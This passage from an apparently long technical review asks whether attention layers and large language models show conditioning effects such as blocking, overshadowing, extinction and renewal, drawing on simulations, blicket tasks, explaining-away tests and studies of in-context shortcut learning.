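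### Overshadowing, extinction and renewal

Qiao ran several other conditioning experiments on the same rules. The overshadowing figures in the table come from update rules without training, and the rest come from trained one-layer networks.

| Measure | DeltaNet | Plain linear attention | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshadowing: strength relative to a cue trained alone | 0.135 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
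| Extinction: share of the response lost | 14% | 0.3% | 94% |
| New outcome: share of the old association kept | 0.065 | 0.689 | 0.676 |
| Renewal: return of the response in the first context | Usually none | Not applicable | 39% |

In the overshadowing test, one cue had a key three times as long as the other. Under the delta rule, a cue's share of each update depends on the square of its key's length, so the weaker cue got a tenth of the shared strength. Trained alone, it would have reached about 0.72 after 12 trials. The ratio of 0.10 to 0.72 is about 0.14, close to the simulated 0.135. Softmax scored exactly 1.000 because its weights always add up to one, so if every stored item has the same outcome, the weighted average is that outcome, however poorly the cue matches. A prompt in which every meal ends in a reaction would therefore be a poor test of a softmax model, which is another reason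 to include harmless meals.

The extinction results are less clear than they appear in the table. DeltaNet lost 14 percent of its response when the cue appeared without the outcome, but it also lost 9 percent when unrelated pairs filled the same positions. A further test with two cues showed that some of the loss was specific to the extinguished cue. The response to that cue fell by 10.5 percent, and the response to the other fell by 1.6 percent. The softmax result depended on how Qiao encoded the cues. Networks trained on cues with overlapping features lost only 3 to 5 percent of their response, instead of 94 percent.

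The models differed much more clearly when a cue was re-paired with a new outcome. After five trials of A with U and then five of A with W, DeltaNet had almost completely replaced the old association, while softmax and plain linear attention returned a roughly equal mixture of both outcomes. If a document gives a customer's account number and later corrects it, a single delta layer would mostly return the correction, while a single softmax layer like the one tested might retrieve both numbers.

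In the renewal test, the network learned about A with one context cue, underwent extinction with another, and then received A with the first context cue again. In softmax networks, the response returned by 39 percent with one layer and 44 percent with two, beyond what the cue and the context would contribute separately. The response can return because the original items are still in memory and the first context makes them a better match again. Of 21 networks with error-correcting rules, 18 showed no such return, and the other three were among those with the strongest extinction.

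Rats show both blocking and renewal. In these small networks, DeltaNet layers showed blocking and softmax layers showed renewal, but neither kind of layer alone reproduced both effects.

Qiao also looked for spontaneous recovery, the return of an extinguished response after a delay, and found little. When Qiao kept the tests within the range of positions used in training and subtracted the response to a new cue, the largest average rise was 0.29 percent. Without these controls, two-layer DeltaNet networks had seemed to recover about 8 percent of the response. This was because some tests came at later positions than any in training, for which the networks had never learned a representation, and because the networks tended to produce whatever outcome had been common in the sequence, even for a new cue. Tests of large models need a similar baseline, because a model that has just read about 16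 allergic reactions may predict another for any food.

### Can these layers learn which cues deserve attention?

The delta rule does not cover theories in which animals learn how much attention to pay to a cue. In 1980, John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed that a cue is easier to learn about when its outcomes have recently been surprising. Qiao added this idea to DeltaNet by letting each cue's past errors adjust its learning rate. The resulting layer, PH-attention, showed slightly more blocking than DeltaNet (0.278 on the summation test).

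In a task where some cues kept changing their outcomes and others were stable but noisy, the extra mechanism did not help. Accuracy was 0.755, compared with 0.759 for DeltaNet, although setting the ideal rate for each cue by hand would have added 0.07. The mechanism did not help because the layer could not distinguish large errors caused by a changed outcome from those caused by a noisy observation. With less noise, the layer beat DeltaNet in all ten paired runs, but only by 0.003.

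### What would backward blocking require?

DeltaNet shows no backward blocking, for the same reason as the Rescorla-Wagner learner. A later trial of A changes the matrix only along the direction of A's key, so B stays at 0.50 if the keys for A and B don't overlap. If they do overlap, B's strength rises, to 0.64 with an overlap of 0.3 and 0.78 with an overlap of 0.6. The layer predicts the opposite of backward blocking for foods with similar representations.

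A layer could instead use least squares, which finds the strengths that best fit all the trials so far. After the compound trials, V_A + V_B must be about 1, and least squares splits this evenly between A and B. Once A alone also leads to the outcome, the only good fit is 1 for A and 0 for B. In Qiao's simulation, B's strength fell from 0.50 to 0.0001.

von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, built a language model with layers of this kind and trained versions with up to a billion parameters. The layer stores two matrices. One adds up keys multiplied by values, as in linear attention, and the other adds up keys multiplied by keys. The second matrix is a record of which cues have occurred together, which is exactly what the Rescorla-Wagner learner lacks. Dayan and Kakade's learner used similar information when it tracked how its uncertainties about the light and the sound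 were correlated. Qiao's result concerns the mathematics of least squares, however, and not a trained MesaNet, whose layers also forget old items and may represent a compound as something new.

The comparison also shows that competition need not happen during learning. Tumma, Loo and Rus (2026) proved in *Preconditioned DeltaNet* that a layer can reach the exact least-squares answer in two equivalent ways. It can correct each update as it writes, or it can store every pair, as plain linear attention does, and correct the query when it reads. In the second case, the layer stores B's association with the outcome in full, and blocking arises only at the test.

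Psychologists likewise disagree about whether animals fail to learn about a blocked cue or learn about it but withhold the response. Test answers could not settle the question for these layers, because both versions produce the same answers.

The exact method requires a lot of computation, so Tumma and colleagues' practical version keeps only the diagonal of the second matrix, which records how strongly each feature has occurred but not which features occurred together. If A and B use separate features, this version should again fail to produce backward blocking, because later trials of A could not affect what the model has learned about B.

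### Could a deep softmax transformer still show blocking?

The near-zero score for softmax comes from networks with one or two layers and no other processing steps, trained on random pairs. Large language models have dozens of layers, and their training text contains many cases in which one cause makes another unnecessary. They may have learned to produce blocking, even though a single attention layer does not do so by default.

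One possibility is that the models perform several steps of learning within a single pass through the text. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues found a way to set the weights of a linear attention layer so that it carries out one step of gradient descent, the standard method for gradually reducing a model's errors. Irie and Gershman explain that each stored value in this construction is the error that a starting guess makes on one example, and that the layer adds up the corrections from all examples at once. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues also reported in 2023 that transformers can implement gradient descent in context.

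One such step does not produce blocking. If all strengths start at zero, every meal with a reaction produces the same error, so B receives eight equal corrections in both the blocking prompt and the control. With a step size of 0.02, B's strength is 0.16 in both.

A second step produces a difference. In the blocking prompt, A has a strength of 0.32 because it appeared at 16 meals, so the prediction for the compound is 0.48, compared with 0.32 in the control. The remaining error is therefore smaller in the blocking prompt, and B rises to 0.24, compared with 0.27 in the control. With enough steps, the strengths approach the least-squares answer, which is 0 for B after blocking and 0.50 in the control. If each layer performed one step, blocking would grow with depth. It would also be equally strong in forward and backward order, because every step uses all the meals.

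It is less certain that trained models work this way. A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. *On Understanding Attention-Based In-Context Learning for Categorical Data* (2024) discusses research on transformers that learn linear functions, more complex functions and even Bayesian models from context. A model that approximated Bayesian inference would also show forward and backward blocking, but its answer for B, unlike that of least squares, should depend on the proportion of the other foods that are causes.

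Some trained transformers use methods that match no textbook algorithm. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a three-layer softmax transformer to find rewards in small grids and branching mazes, using records of earlier exploration in its context. It often performed nearly optimally after a single encounter with the reward, and in over 60 percent of grid tests it took a shortcut it had never seen. The network did some of the calculation while reading the earlier records, stored the results alongside them and retrieved those results when it had to choose. This method did not fit the standard kinds of reinforcement learning.

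This matters for blocking because stored tokens in a deep softmax model can contain more than the words at that point. When the model processes the first meal containing both A and B, an early layer could retrieve the earlier reactions to A, and a later layer could then store the new reaction as already expected. The model would then have a form of prediction error, even though no layer contains the delta rule. Fang and Rajan's study does not show that language models do this with cues and outcomes. But because they might, the near-zero result from Qiao's softmax networks cannot rule out blocking in large ones.

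### Models that mix the two kinds of layer

Some large models already combine softmax layers, for precise retrieval, with linear layers, for efficiency. Qiao lists three such models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses Gated DeltaNet and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear uses Kimi Delta Attention, both of which use a prediction error to update their memory. The third, MiniMax-01 from MiniMax, uses lightning attention, which has no error term.

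If the linear layers strongly influence behavior, the first two models should show more blocking than the third, and later corrections in a prompt should replace earlier statements more completely. The softmax layers could hide either effect because they keep the original statements. They could also bring back an apparently overwritten association when its original context returns.

According to Qiao, nobody has yet run these tests on a full-scale model of this type. Differences in size and training data would confound a direct comparison of the three models. A better experiment would train matched models that differ only in the write rule of their linear layers, and include a version with softmax attention alone. It would also vary the length of the compound phase, because both delta-rule models use decay, which makes blocking fade with more compound trials.

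## Do pretrained models discount a redundant cause?

No published study appears to have run Kamin's design on a large pretrained language model. Studies of blocking, retrospective revaluation and blicket tasks (a family of causal puzzles) have not compared such a model's answer for B after earlier trials of A with its answer after earlier trials of an unrelated cue. Qiao made that comparison only in networks of one or two layers, and lists the lack of tests on large pretrained models as a limitation.

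Two papers seem relevant but do not test whether cues compete. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) discusses a "blocking advantage" in people and neural networks, but the term there refers to the benefit of practicing similar trials in groups. *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) reports that pretrained models learned paired associations from their prompts with 90 to 100 percent accuracy. A blocking experiment requires this ability, but the ability does not show that cues compete. In two of the models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, accuracy rose but then fell after many repetitions, even though the text still fit in the context window. A very long first phase in a blocking experiment could therefore weaken the learned association with cue A instead of strengthening it.

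The available evidence comes from related tasks, in which a model judges a possible cause when something else could explain the effect. These tasks differ from blocking in what the prompt contains and what the model judges.

| Task | What the prompt contains | What the model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Which cues occurred on each trial and whether the outcome followed | Whether B causes the outcome |
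| Explaining away | A statement that A and B both cause an effect, and a case in which the effect occurred | Whether B was present in that case |
| Blicket puzzle | Which objects were on a machine and whether it lit up | Whether B can light the machine |
| Contingency judgment | Which patients had a treatment and which recovered | Whether the treatment works |

### Two causes that the prompt already names

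In one explaining-away task, the prompt states that high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. The prompt then describes a society with high mobility and high urbanization, and the model rates from 0 to 100 how likely it is that interest in religion is low. High urbanization is enough to explain the mobility, so the rating should be lower than for a society with high mobility and low urbanization.

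This task and ten related ones come from a 2017 experiment by Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann with 48 students at New York University. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) gave them to four models that are now long out of date. GPT-4o explained away most strongly, followed by Claude 3 Opus and then the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro instead rated one cause as more likely when the other was present. They did so again, and more than the students, when the prompt gave no information about the effect, although the two causes were supposed to be independent. These two models seem to have treated everything connected with social mobility as going together, rather than treating the causes as competing.

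In 2026, Dettki and colleagues extended the comparison to more than 20 models, using the same human data. With A and B as the two causes, their measure of explaining away is:

EA = P(B present | effect, A absent) − P(B present | effect, A present)

If a model rates B at 95 when A is absent and at 50 when A is present, EA is 0.45. A value of zero or less means no explaining away. The students scored about 0.1. Most models scored well above that, and many scored higher still when they reasoned in writing before answering. Irrelevant text in the prompt reduced the effect in many models, and written reasoning largely restored it.

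The prompts do not specify how often the causes occur or how reliably they work, so the right answer depends on what the reader assumes, and a higher value is not necessarily better. The table shows the EA that follows from three sets of assumptions, all with each cause present half the time.

| Each cause works | Unmentioned causes produce the effect | B, if A is absent | B, if A is present | EA |
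|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Never | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% of the time | 20% of the time | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| 50% of the time | 40% of the time | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.09 |

When Dettki and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to the answers, most models were closer to the top row than the students were. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched it almost exactly, treating the stated causes as sufficient and ignoring all others. The students allowed more for unmentioned causes. The prompts didn't specify whether to consider such causes, so part of the gap could come from different assumptions rather than better or worse reasoning. The students also answered with a slider that started at 50, which may have kept their ratings near the middle and made the differences between those ratings smaller. Even so, earlier analyses concluded that people often explain away less than they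 should.

These results are only indirectly about blocking. The prompt states that B is a cause, so the model only has to decide whether B was present on one occasion. A model could do this perfectly by applying the stated rule, yet still give full credit to a redundant food in the allergy puzzle if it mostly counts how often the food and the reaction occurred together.

The tasks do share one step. A Bayesian learner in the allergy puzzle leaves B's probability unchanged at the compound meals because A already accounts for the reactions. Given the 2026 results, many models can probably take this step when the prompt states that A is a cause. No one has tested whether they take it when they have to learn from earlier meals that A is a cause.

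### Blicket machines and the missing comparison

Blicket tasks are closer to blocking because the learner has to discover the causes from cases. Developmental psychologists show children a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. The children see several combinations and then judge which objects are blickets. The study with common and rare causes that Griffiths and colleagues describe used such a machine.

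Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *ACRE*, turned the task into 30,000 picture puzzles for AI systems. Each has six demonstrations followed by four questions, which the researchers sorted by the kind of evidence they require. For questions about a single object, B, the main patterns are these:

| Name in ACRE | Evidence | Is B a blicket? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | B alone lights the machine | Yes |
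| Indirect | A and B together light it, but A alone does not | Yes |
| Screening-off | A and B together light it, but B alone does not | No |
| Backward-blocking | A and B together light it, A alone also lights it or goes untested, and B alone goes untested | Undetermined |

*Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) reports tests of large language models on these "backward-blocking" questions, among others, with words in place of the pictures. GPT-4 answered 27 percent of all the questions correctly, less than the 33 percent expected from guessing among the three answers. It did relatively well on the backward-blocking questions because it very often replied that it could not answer. The researchers counted this as "undetermined", which is always the correct answer in that category. When bare symbols replaced the descriptions, GPT-4 scored 51 percent, and its correct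 answers were spread more evenly across the four kinds of evidence. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably do much better.

A better score would still not show backward blocking, because "undetermined" is correct both with and without a redundant cause. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of text tasks for training models, has an example in which a yellow metal sphere and a red metal cylinder light the machine together and neither appears alone. The correct answer to whether the sphere is a blicket is "undetermined". If the cylinder then lit the machine alone, the answer would still be "undetermined", but with a prior of 1/2, the probability that the sphere is a blicket would have fallen from 2/3 to 1/2. This fall is backward blocking, and a model can't report it when it has only three labels to choose from.

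Comparing the indirect pattern with the backward-blocking pattern would not solve the problem. If a model answers "on" for B after A has failed alone and "undetermined" after A has succeeded alone, the whole difference could come from increased belief in B after A's failure. That was nearly the case for the students in Vogel and colleagues' study, who revised their ratings of B far more after A proved harmless than after A caused a reaction. A sound test would compare the backward-blocking prompt with one in which an unrelated object, C, lights the machine alone instead of A, and would ask the model for a probability for B in both.

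Results from models trained on the puzzles themselves don't answer the question either. *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (2020) reports that a network called Aloe achieved by far the best results on ACRE's backward-blocking questions. But Aloe was trained on the dataset's own problems, where "undetermined" is the right label for a recognizable pattern, whereas Kamin's rats were not taught which cues to ignore.

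Other blicket tests of language models contain even less competition between causes. In the vignette from *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), object A lights the machine on its own and object B does not, so a model can judge each object separately. GPT-3 answered correctly. In *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023), Google's LaMDA did badly on several blicket tasks and was largely unable to keep track of the evidence. In *BABYREASONINGBENCH*, Dhole (2026) gave two very small models trained on child-directed text 11 blicket questions each. They scored 64 and 73 percent, a difference of one question.

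### Is one cause enough, or does it take several?

Newer studies let the model choose which objects to put on the machine, without telling it which rule the machine follows. The machine may light when any one blicket is on it (an either-cause rule) or only when every blicket is on it at once (an all-causes rule). GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, found that models were biased toward either-cause rules, much as human adults are. Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, summarize the result by saying that models succeed reliably on either-cause machines and fail on all-causes machines.

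This bias should work against backward blocking, even though a model that thinks one cause is enough doesn't need B to explain the machine lighting once A has worked alone. Suppose there are only two objects, at least one is a blicket, and every combination of rule and blickets is equally likely, which gives six possibilities. All six fit the evidence when A and B light the machine together, and B is a blicket in four of them, so the probability that B is a blicket is 2/3.

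When A then lights the machine alone, three possibilities remain. Two are that A is the only blicket, under either rule, and the third is that both objects are blickets and one is enough. B is a blicket in only one of the three, so its probability falls to 1/3. For a learner who considers only either-cause rules, it falls to 1/2. The bias toward either-cause rules should therefore weaken backward blocking. Stating the rule in the prompt would remove this complication from a blocking test.

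Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) compared models with adults on a similar machine in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*. They called the hidden causes "nexioms" so that neither people nor models would recognize the task. Two of four objects were nexioms, and the learner could test any combination before naming the nexioms and the rule. The table shows how often learners got both right, based on 51 adults per rule and 24 trials per rule for each model.

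| Learner | Either-cause rule | All-causes rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46% | 4% |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules. Samiei and colleagues also report that even strong models generally scored below the "top" adults on the all-causes rule, but they defined that group as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten it. The difference between a model's scores on the two rules is more informative. DeepSeek Reasoner solved every either-cause machine but only a third of the all-causes machines, which fits the bias that GX-Chen and colleagues found.

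High scores on this task do not show that a model discounts redundant causes. A learner who has seen A and B work together, and then A alone, can test B. The result settles whether B works, so the learner never has to judge B from ambiguous evidence, which is when blocking could occur. In a blocking experiment the evidence is fixed, so the model is in the position of the adults who only watched someone else's tests. On all-causes machines, 45 percent of those adults identified the right objects, compared with 69 percent of adults who chose their own tests.

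The record of tests could still help to separate uncertainty about B from a firm belief that it is or isn't a blicket. After A lights the machine alone, a learner who is unsure about B should test it alone soon, while one who is already sure has little reason to. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), a study of confirmation bias in models, describes a format that could reveal more, in which tests of the machine alternate with guesses about the blickets and the rule for 45 turns in total. If A and B light the machine together and A then lights it alone, the next guess shows whether the model has stopped counting B as a blicket. A run in which C is tested alone instead of A would provide the comparison.

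### Treatments that make no difference

Contingency judgment also requires a model to learn from cases, and it resembles cue competition. In one example from Carro and colleagues, 40 of 100 patients who take a pill recover, and so do 40 of 100 patients who do not. The pill competes with everything else about the patients' situation, such as rest, time and the hospital itself.

The Rescorla-Wagner equation can treat this background as a cue that is present for every patient. The untreated patients recover 40 percent of the time, so the background's strength settles around 0.4. The treated patients also recover 40 percent of the time, which the background already predicts, so the pill's strength settles around zero. A contiguity rule doesn't correct for the background, so it increases the pill's strength at each of the 40 recoveries that followed it. A learner who believes the pill works therefore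 seems to be counting pairings and ignoring what the background predicts.

The three models that Carro and colleagues tested usually rated the treatments as at least somewhat effective, although the correct rating was zero. Across 1,000 scenarios, GPT-4o mini never answered zero, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 4.6 percent of the time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so 20.5 percent of the time. Gemini's ratings varied so much that some of its zeros may have been noise.

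These ratings don't rule out cue competition in the models. Even the lowest of the three averages, 33, could come from a model that discounts the treatment heavily but avoids the ends of the scale. The paper describes a scale "from 1 to 100" on which 0 means that the treatment has no effect. If the prompts used the same wording, a model following them literally had a reason not to answer 0. The models also had to answer as a doctor or medical researcher, which may have raised their ratings, because in ordinary text treatments tested on patients often have some effect.

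The treatment made no difference in any scenario, so the study has no comparison that could separate these explanations. Suppose there are two lists, each with 40 recoveries among 100 treated patients. In the first list 40 untreated patients also recover, and in the second none do. A model that only counts pairings would rate the treatment the same in both lists, while a model that attributes some recoveries to the background would rate it lower in the first. The difference between the ratings would measure competition even if the model never used the bottom of the scale.

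Carro and colleagues suggest testing treatments that do make a difference and varying the order of the patients. Putting all the untreated patients first would bring the task still closer to Kamin's experiment, because the background would already predict the recoveries when the treatment appeared, much as the noise already predicted the shock when the light appeared. In the Rescorla-Wagner equation, the treatment would then gain almost no strength on average. If treated patients came first, the treatment would gain strength early. It would lose that strength if more treated patients followed the untreated ones, because the untreated patients' recoveries would strengthen the background and the next treated patients would recover less often than the two cues together predicted. If no treated patients followed, the treatment would keep its strength even though it has no effect.

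## Does a prominent feature overshadow a weaker one in examples?

Overshadowing should be easier to test in a prompt than blocking because it has only one training phase. Kamin's rats learned to fear a quiet noise when it was the only cue, but hardly learned to fear it when a light came on at the same time. Labeled examples in a prompt also combine cues. If the positive film reviews are longer than the negative ones, or end in exclamation marks, a model could label the next review by its sentiment, length or punctuation.

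### Examples that fit two rules

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), Si, Friedman and colleagues wrote prompts in which two features predicted the labels equally well. For example, every review labeled 1 is positive and ends in an exclamation mark, and every review labeled 0 is negative and ends in a period. These examples are underspecified because they fit two rules. The model then labels reviews in which the features disagree, such as a complaint that ends in an exclamation mark. If it labels the complaint 1, it has used punctuation rather than sentiment.

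Each prompt had 16 examples in random order, eight for each label. The texts were film and restaurant reviews, toxic and harmless online comments, pairs of sentences in which the first might imply the second, and yes-or-no questions about a passage. The rival features included length, topic, capital letters and shared words. Si and colleagues tested two long-outdated versions of GPT-3: davinci, the original model, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. The table shows how often each model followed the intended feature instead of its rival, so 50 percent means no preference.

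| Intended feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | 89% | 97% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 46% | 46% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 32% | 66% |
| Answer to a question | 38% | 73% |

Both models relied much more on sentiment than on the competing features. On the sentence pairs and questions, davinci tended to use the superficial features, while text-davinci-002 tended to use the intended ones, perhaps because its extra training had included similar tasks.

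Si and colleagues then changed the prompts to favor the rival feature. They added an instruction that named it, replaced 0 and 1 with meaningful labels such as "movie" and "other", or explained the answer after each example. In another version, they changed half of the examples so that only the rival feature matched the labels in all 16. The next table shows how often text-davinci-002 followed punctuation or topic instead of sentiment with these changes.

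| Change to the prompt | Followed punctuation | Followed topic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Instruction | about 15% | 98.9% |
| Meaningful labels | 3.4% | 99.5% |
| Explanations | 49.5% | 73.6% |
| Half of the examples changed | 2.0% | 99.3% |

Almost any change switched the model from sentiment to topic, but none made it reliably follow punctuation. Even with explanations, it followed punctuation 49.5 percent of the time, about what guessing would produce. Averaged over all tasks, instructions raised the use of the rival feature by 24 points in text-davinci-002 and lowered it by 2 in davinci.

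### The missing comparison

A preference for sentiment counts as overshadowing only if the model would have learned the punctuation rule better without competition from sentiment. The study has no condition in which the less preferred feature is trained alone. Its test also can't measure how well the model learned each feature, because the two percentages always add up to 100. A model that had learned both rules perfectly but relied on sentiment slightly more would score zero on punctuation.

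A better test would use neutral sentences, such as "The shop opens at nine", with either a period or an exclamation mark. One group of prompts would contain examples in which punctuation and sentiment both predict the label, and the other would contain neutral examples in which only punctuation does. The table gives invented results for three models, with chance at 50 percent.

| Model | Followed punctuation when it conflicted with sentiment | Correct on neutral sentences after joint training | Correct on neutral sentences after training alone |
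|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 55% | 95% |
| Second | 1% | 55% | 55% |
| Third | 1% | 95% | 95% |

All three look the same in the conflict test, but only the first shows overshadowing, with a loss of 40 points. The second can hardly learn the punctuation rule. The third learns it equally well either way but follows sentiment when the two disagree. Qiao's simulations of attention rules compared joint training with training alone, but no such comparison seems to exist for a large pretrained model.

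Neutral training sentences resemble the neutral test sentences more than reviews do, and this similarity alone could raise accuracy. A second control could keep the reviews but make sentiment useless for predicting the label, by putting four positive and four negative reviews under each label. Punctuation would still match the label every time.

Si and colleagues' last change to the prompt came close to this control. Sentiment matched the label in eight examples and contradicted it in the other eight, while the rival feature matched it in all 16. Text-davinci-002 still followed punctuation only 2 percent of the time, so its neglect of punctuation probably had little to do with how well sentiment predicted the label in the prompt. The result for topic looks more like overshadowing, because the model almost always used topic once sentiment no longer predicted the label. But a learner without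 cue competition could produce the same result. Suppose it counts how often each feature matches the label, follows the one with the higher count and breaks ties in favor of sentiment. It would choose sentiment when both features match in all 16 examples, and topic when sentiment matches in only eight.

### Shortcuts in newer models

A shortcut is a feature that goes with the right answer in the examples but isn't part of the intended task. According to *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023), models could pick up a shortcut that appeared in only one example, and larger models were more likely to use shortcuts.

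Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, tested whether five models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3, use text length as a shortcut. They gave each model 16 examples, with the longest available texts for one label and the shortest for the other. The models did worse on texts whose length did not fit this pattern. The effect generally appeared from about eight examples and usually grew with more. A difference of about three words in average length could be enough to produce it. In a separate test of four sizes of one model family, the effect did not consistently grow or shrink with model size, unlike in the 2023 study.

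The models therefore learned something about length even though the meaning of the texts also predicted the labels. This suggests that meaning didn't completely overshadow length, but it may have partly done so, since Schoch and Ji had no condition in which length was the only useful feature. Two of their main datasets were also designed to be difficult, so length may have been the more prominent feature in those. If so, the question is whether length overshadowed meaning.

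Word order can affect how prominent a feature is. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) showed versions of Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude a green cube called a "dax" and a yellow sphere called a "fep", then asked about a yellow cube. On average, the models named objects by shape more than by color, and this preference was stronger with pictures than with written descriptions. When a description mentioned color first, the models relied less on shape. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may use the order as a hint, since people tend to mention the more informative feature first.

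Experimenters could vary a feature's prominence by changing the order in which features are mentioned, much as Kamin varied the loudness of a noise. They could describe the object as having "color green and shape cube" or "shape cube and color green", then test whether the model learns the second feature less well than when it is the only one mentioned.

### Why does the weaker feature lose?

A model may ignore a feature because it cannot detect it, because it doesn't infer that the feature matters, or because it infers this but doesn't act on it. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, found all three in recent vision-language models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5 families. Each picture combined cues from different objects. For example, a photograph of one object had the name of another written across it.

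With a suitable instruction, the four main models chose the written name at least 98 percent of the time. Five worked examples that always followed the target cue almost never got the models to follow it. When asked to explain the pattern in the examples, the models identified the rule about written names in 74 to 100 percent of their explanations, but they followed it in only 3 to 35 percent of cases. For some other conflicts, such as one between color channels, the models almost never identified the rule, and simple decoders also had difficulty recovering the weaker cue from the models' internal activity.

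Training a cue alone would help to separate these cases. Removing the stronger cue during training may not help a model that can't detect the weaker one, or a model that knows the rule but doesn't apply it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a partial version of this control. The models estimated the position of a marker on a line from a picture and a written statement. The researchers measured the errors with each cue alone, then calculated how much weight an ideal observer would give each one. The models gave the picture a weight of 0.01 to 0.49, compared with an ideal of 0.15 to 0.54. This baseline shows whether a model undervalues a cue it can read, but not whether earlier training with another cue caused the problem.

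Repeated labels can also outweigh the texts they belong to. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, had six base models (models not trained as assistants) label descriptions of dogs after eight examples that all had the label "cat". They were right at most 12 percent of the time, compared with 51 to 86 percent after examples with balanced labels. In Llama 3.2 1B, Liu could read the correct answer from the middle layers almost every time, but later layers replaced it with the repeated label.

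This resembles a rat that has learned about a cue but doesn't respond to it. It isn't overshadowing, because the model learned about dogs in its earlier training and the examples gave it no reason to use that knowledge. A learner that reasoned well from eight identical labels might also conclude that the answer is always "cat". That explains less well why four models, when the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, put 42 to 67 percent of their probability on those words and less than 0.2 percent on "dog".

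Further training can make a model less sensitive to misleading cues, but it may not teach the model when a cue is useful. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two models to give the same answer with and without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". The models learned to resist that hint but improved less on five other kinds of hint, including misleading marks in the worked examples. Hints that named the correct answer lost about as much influence as hints that named a wrong one.

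The evidence is closer to true overshadowing when the weights change during training. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), small networks could learn an easy feature and a harder one that both predicted the label. When the easy feature became more predictive, decoders recovered much less information about the harder one, so the harder feature was poorly represented as well as losing in a conflict test. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model of how trained agents come to value features. The model closely resembles the Rescorla-Wagner equation and predicts both blocking and overshadowing. But in-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, so these results may not apply to examples in a prompt.

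### Competition between possible partners

A different kind of competition appears when a model learns which tokens go together. In *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, Kolling, Vo and Toneva repeated a pair of tokens many times in a prompt and then gave the first token again. They measured how accurately six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families predicted the second token, and how the models' internal representations of the two tokens changed.

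They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. They chose pairs with starting similarities from 0.1 to 0.95 and calculated how much each pair's similarity changed after repetition. While accuracy was high and stable, pairs that began below about 0.5 became more similar, pairs between about 0.55 and 0.75 became less similar, and pairs above that range changed little on average. This U-shaped pattern matches a hypothesis that moderately similar human memories are the most likely to separate during learning.

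The result also depended on the rest of the vocabulary. For each pair, the researchers kept the first token and replaced the second with each of 1,000 others. They defined "vocabulary interference" as the typical similarity between the correct second token and these alternatives. With higher interference, the paired tokens ended up less similar. In very similar pairs, the tokens moved apart when interference was moderate or high but stayed about as similar when it was low. The small average change for those pairs in the first analysis may therefore be the result of opposite changes canceling out.

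In overshadowing, two cues compete to predict one outcome. Each prompt in this study had only one cue, the first token, and the competition was between the correct partner and other tokens that could follow. The main experiment also had no condition that repeated the same tokens without pairing them, so repetition alone could explain some of the changes. The task could be adapted to test overshadowing by putting two tokens before the outcome and comparing later accuracy on the weaker token with accuracy when that token is trained alone.

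### What is knowledge overshadowing?

"Knowledge overshadowing" refers to errors in which common facts from training displace rarer ones. In an example from *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un. The country appears with its leader so often in the training text that the word "singer" has too little effect on the answer.

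To study such errors, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial statements. Two groups of statements shared most of their text but differed in a few distinctive tokens and in the correct answer. One group was 2 to 100 times as common as the other. The researchers measured how often the models gave the common answer to the rarer prompt, relative to how often they correctly gave it to the common prompt. This error rate followed a logarithmic law:

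R(P) = α log(P/P₀)

P is the ratio of common to rare statements, and α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Doubling the ratio from 5 to 10 therefore adds as much to the error rate as doubling it from 50 to 100. The error rate followed similar laws for the length of the whole prompt relative to its distinctive part, and for model size. Larger models made more of these errors, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the models' stronger tendency to compress rare patterns into common ones.

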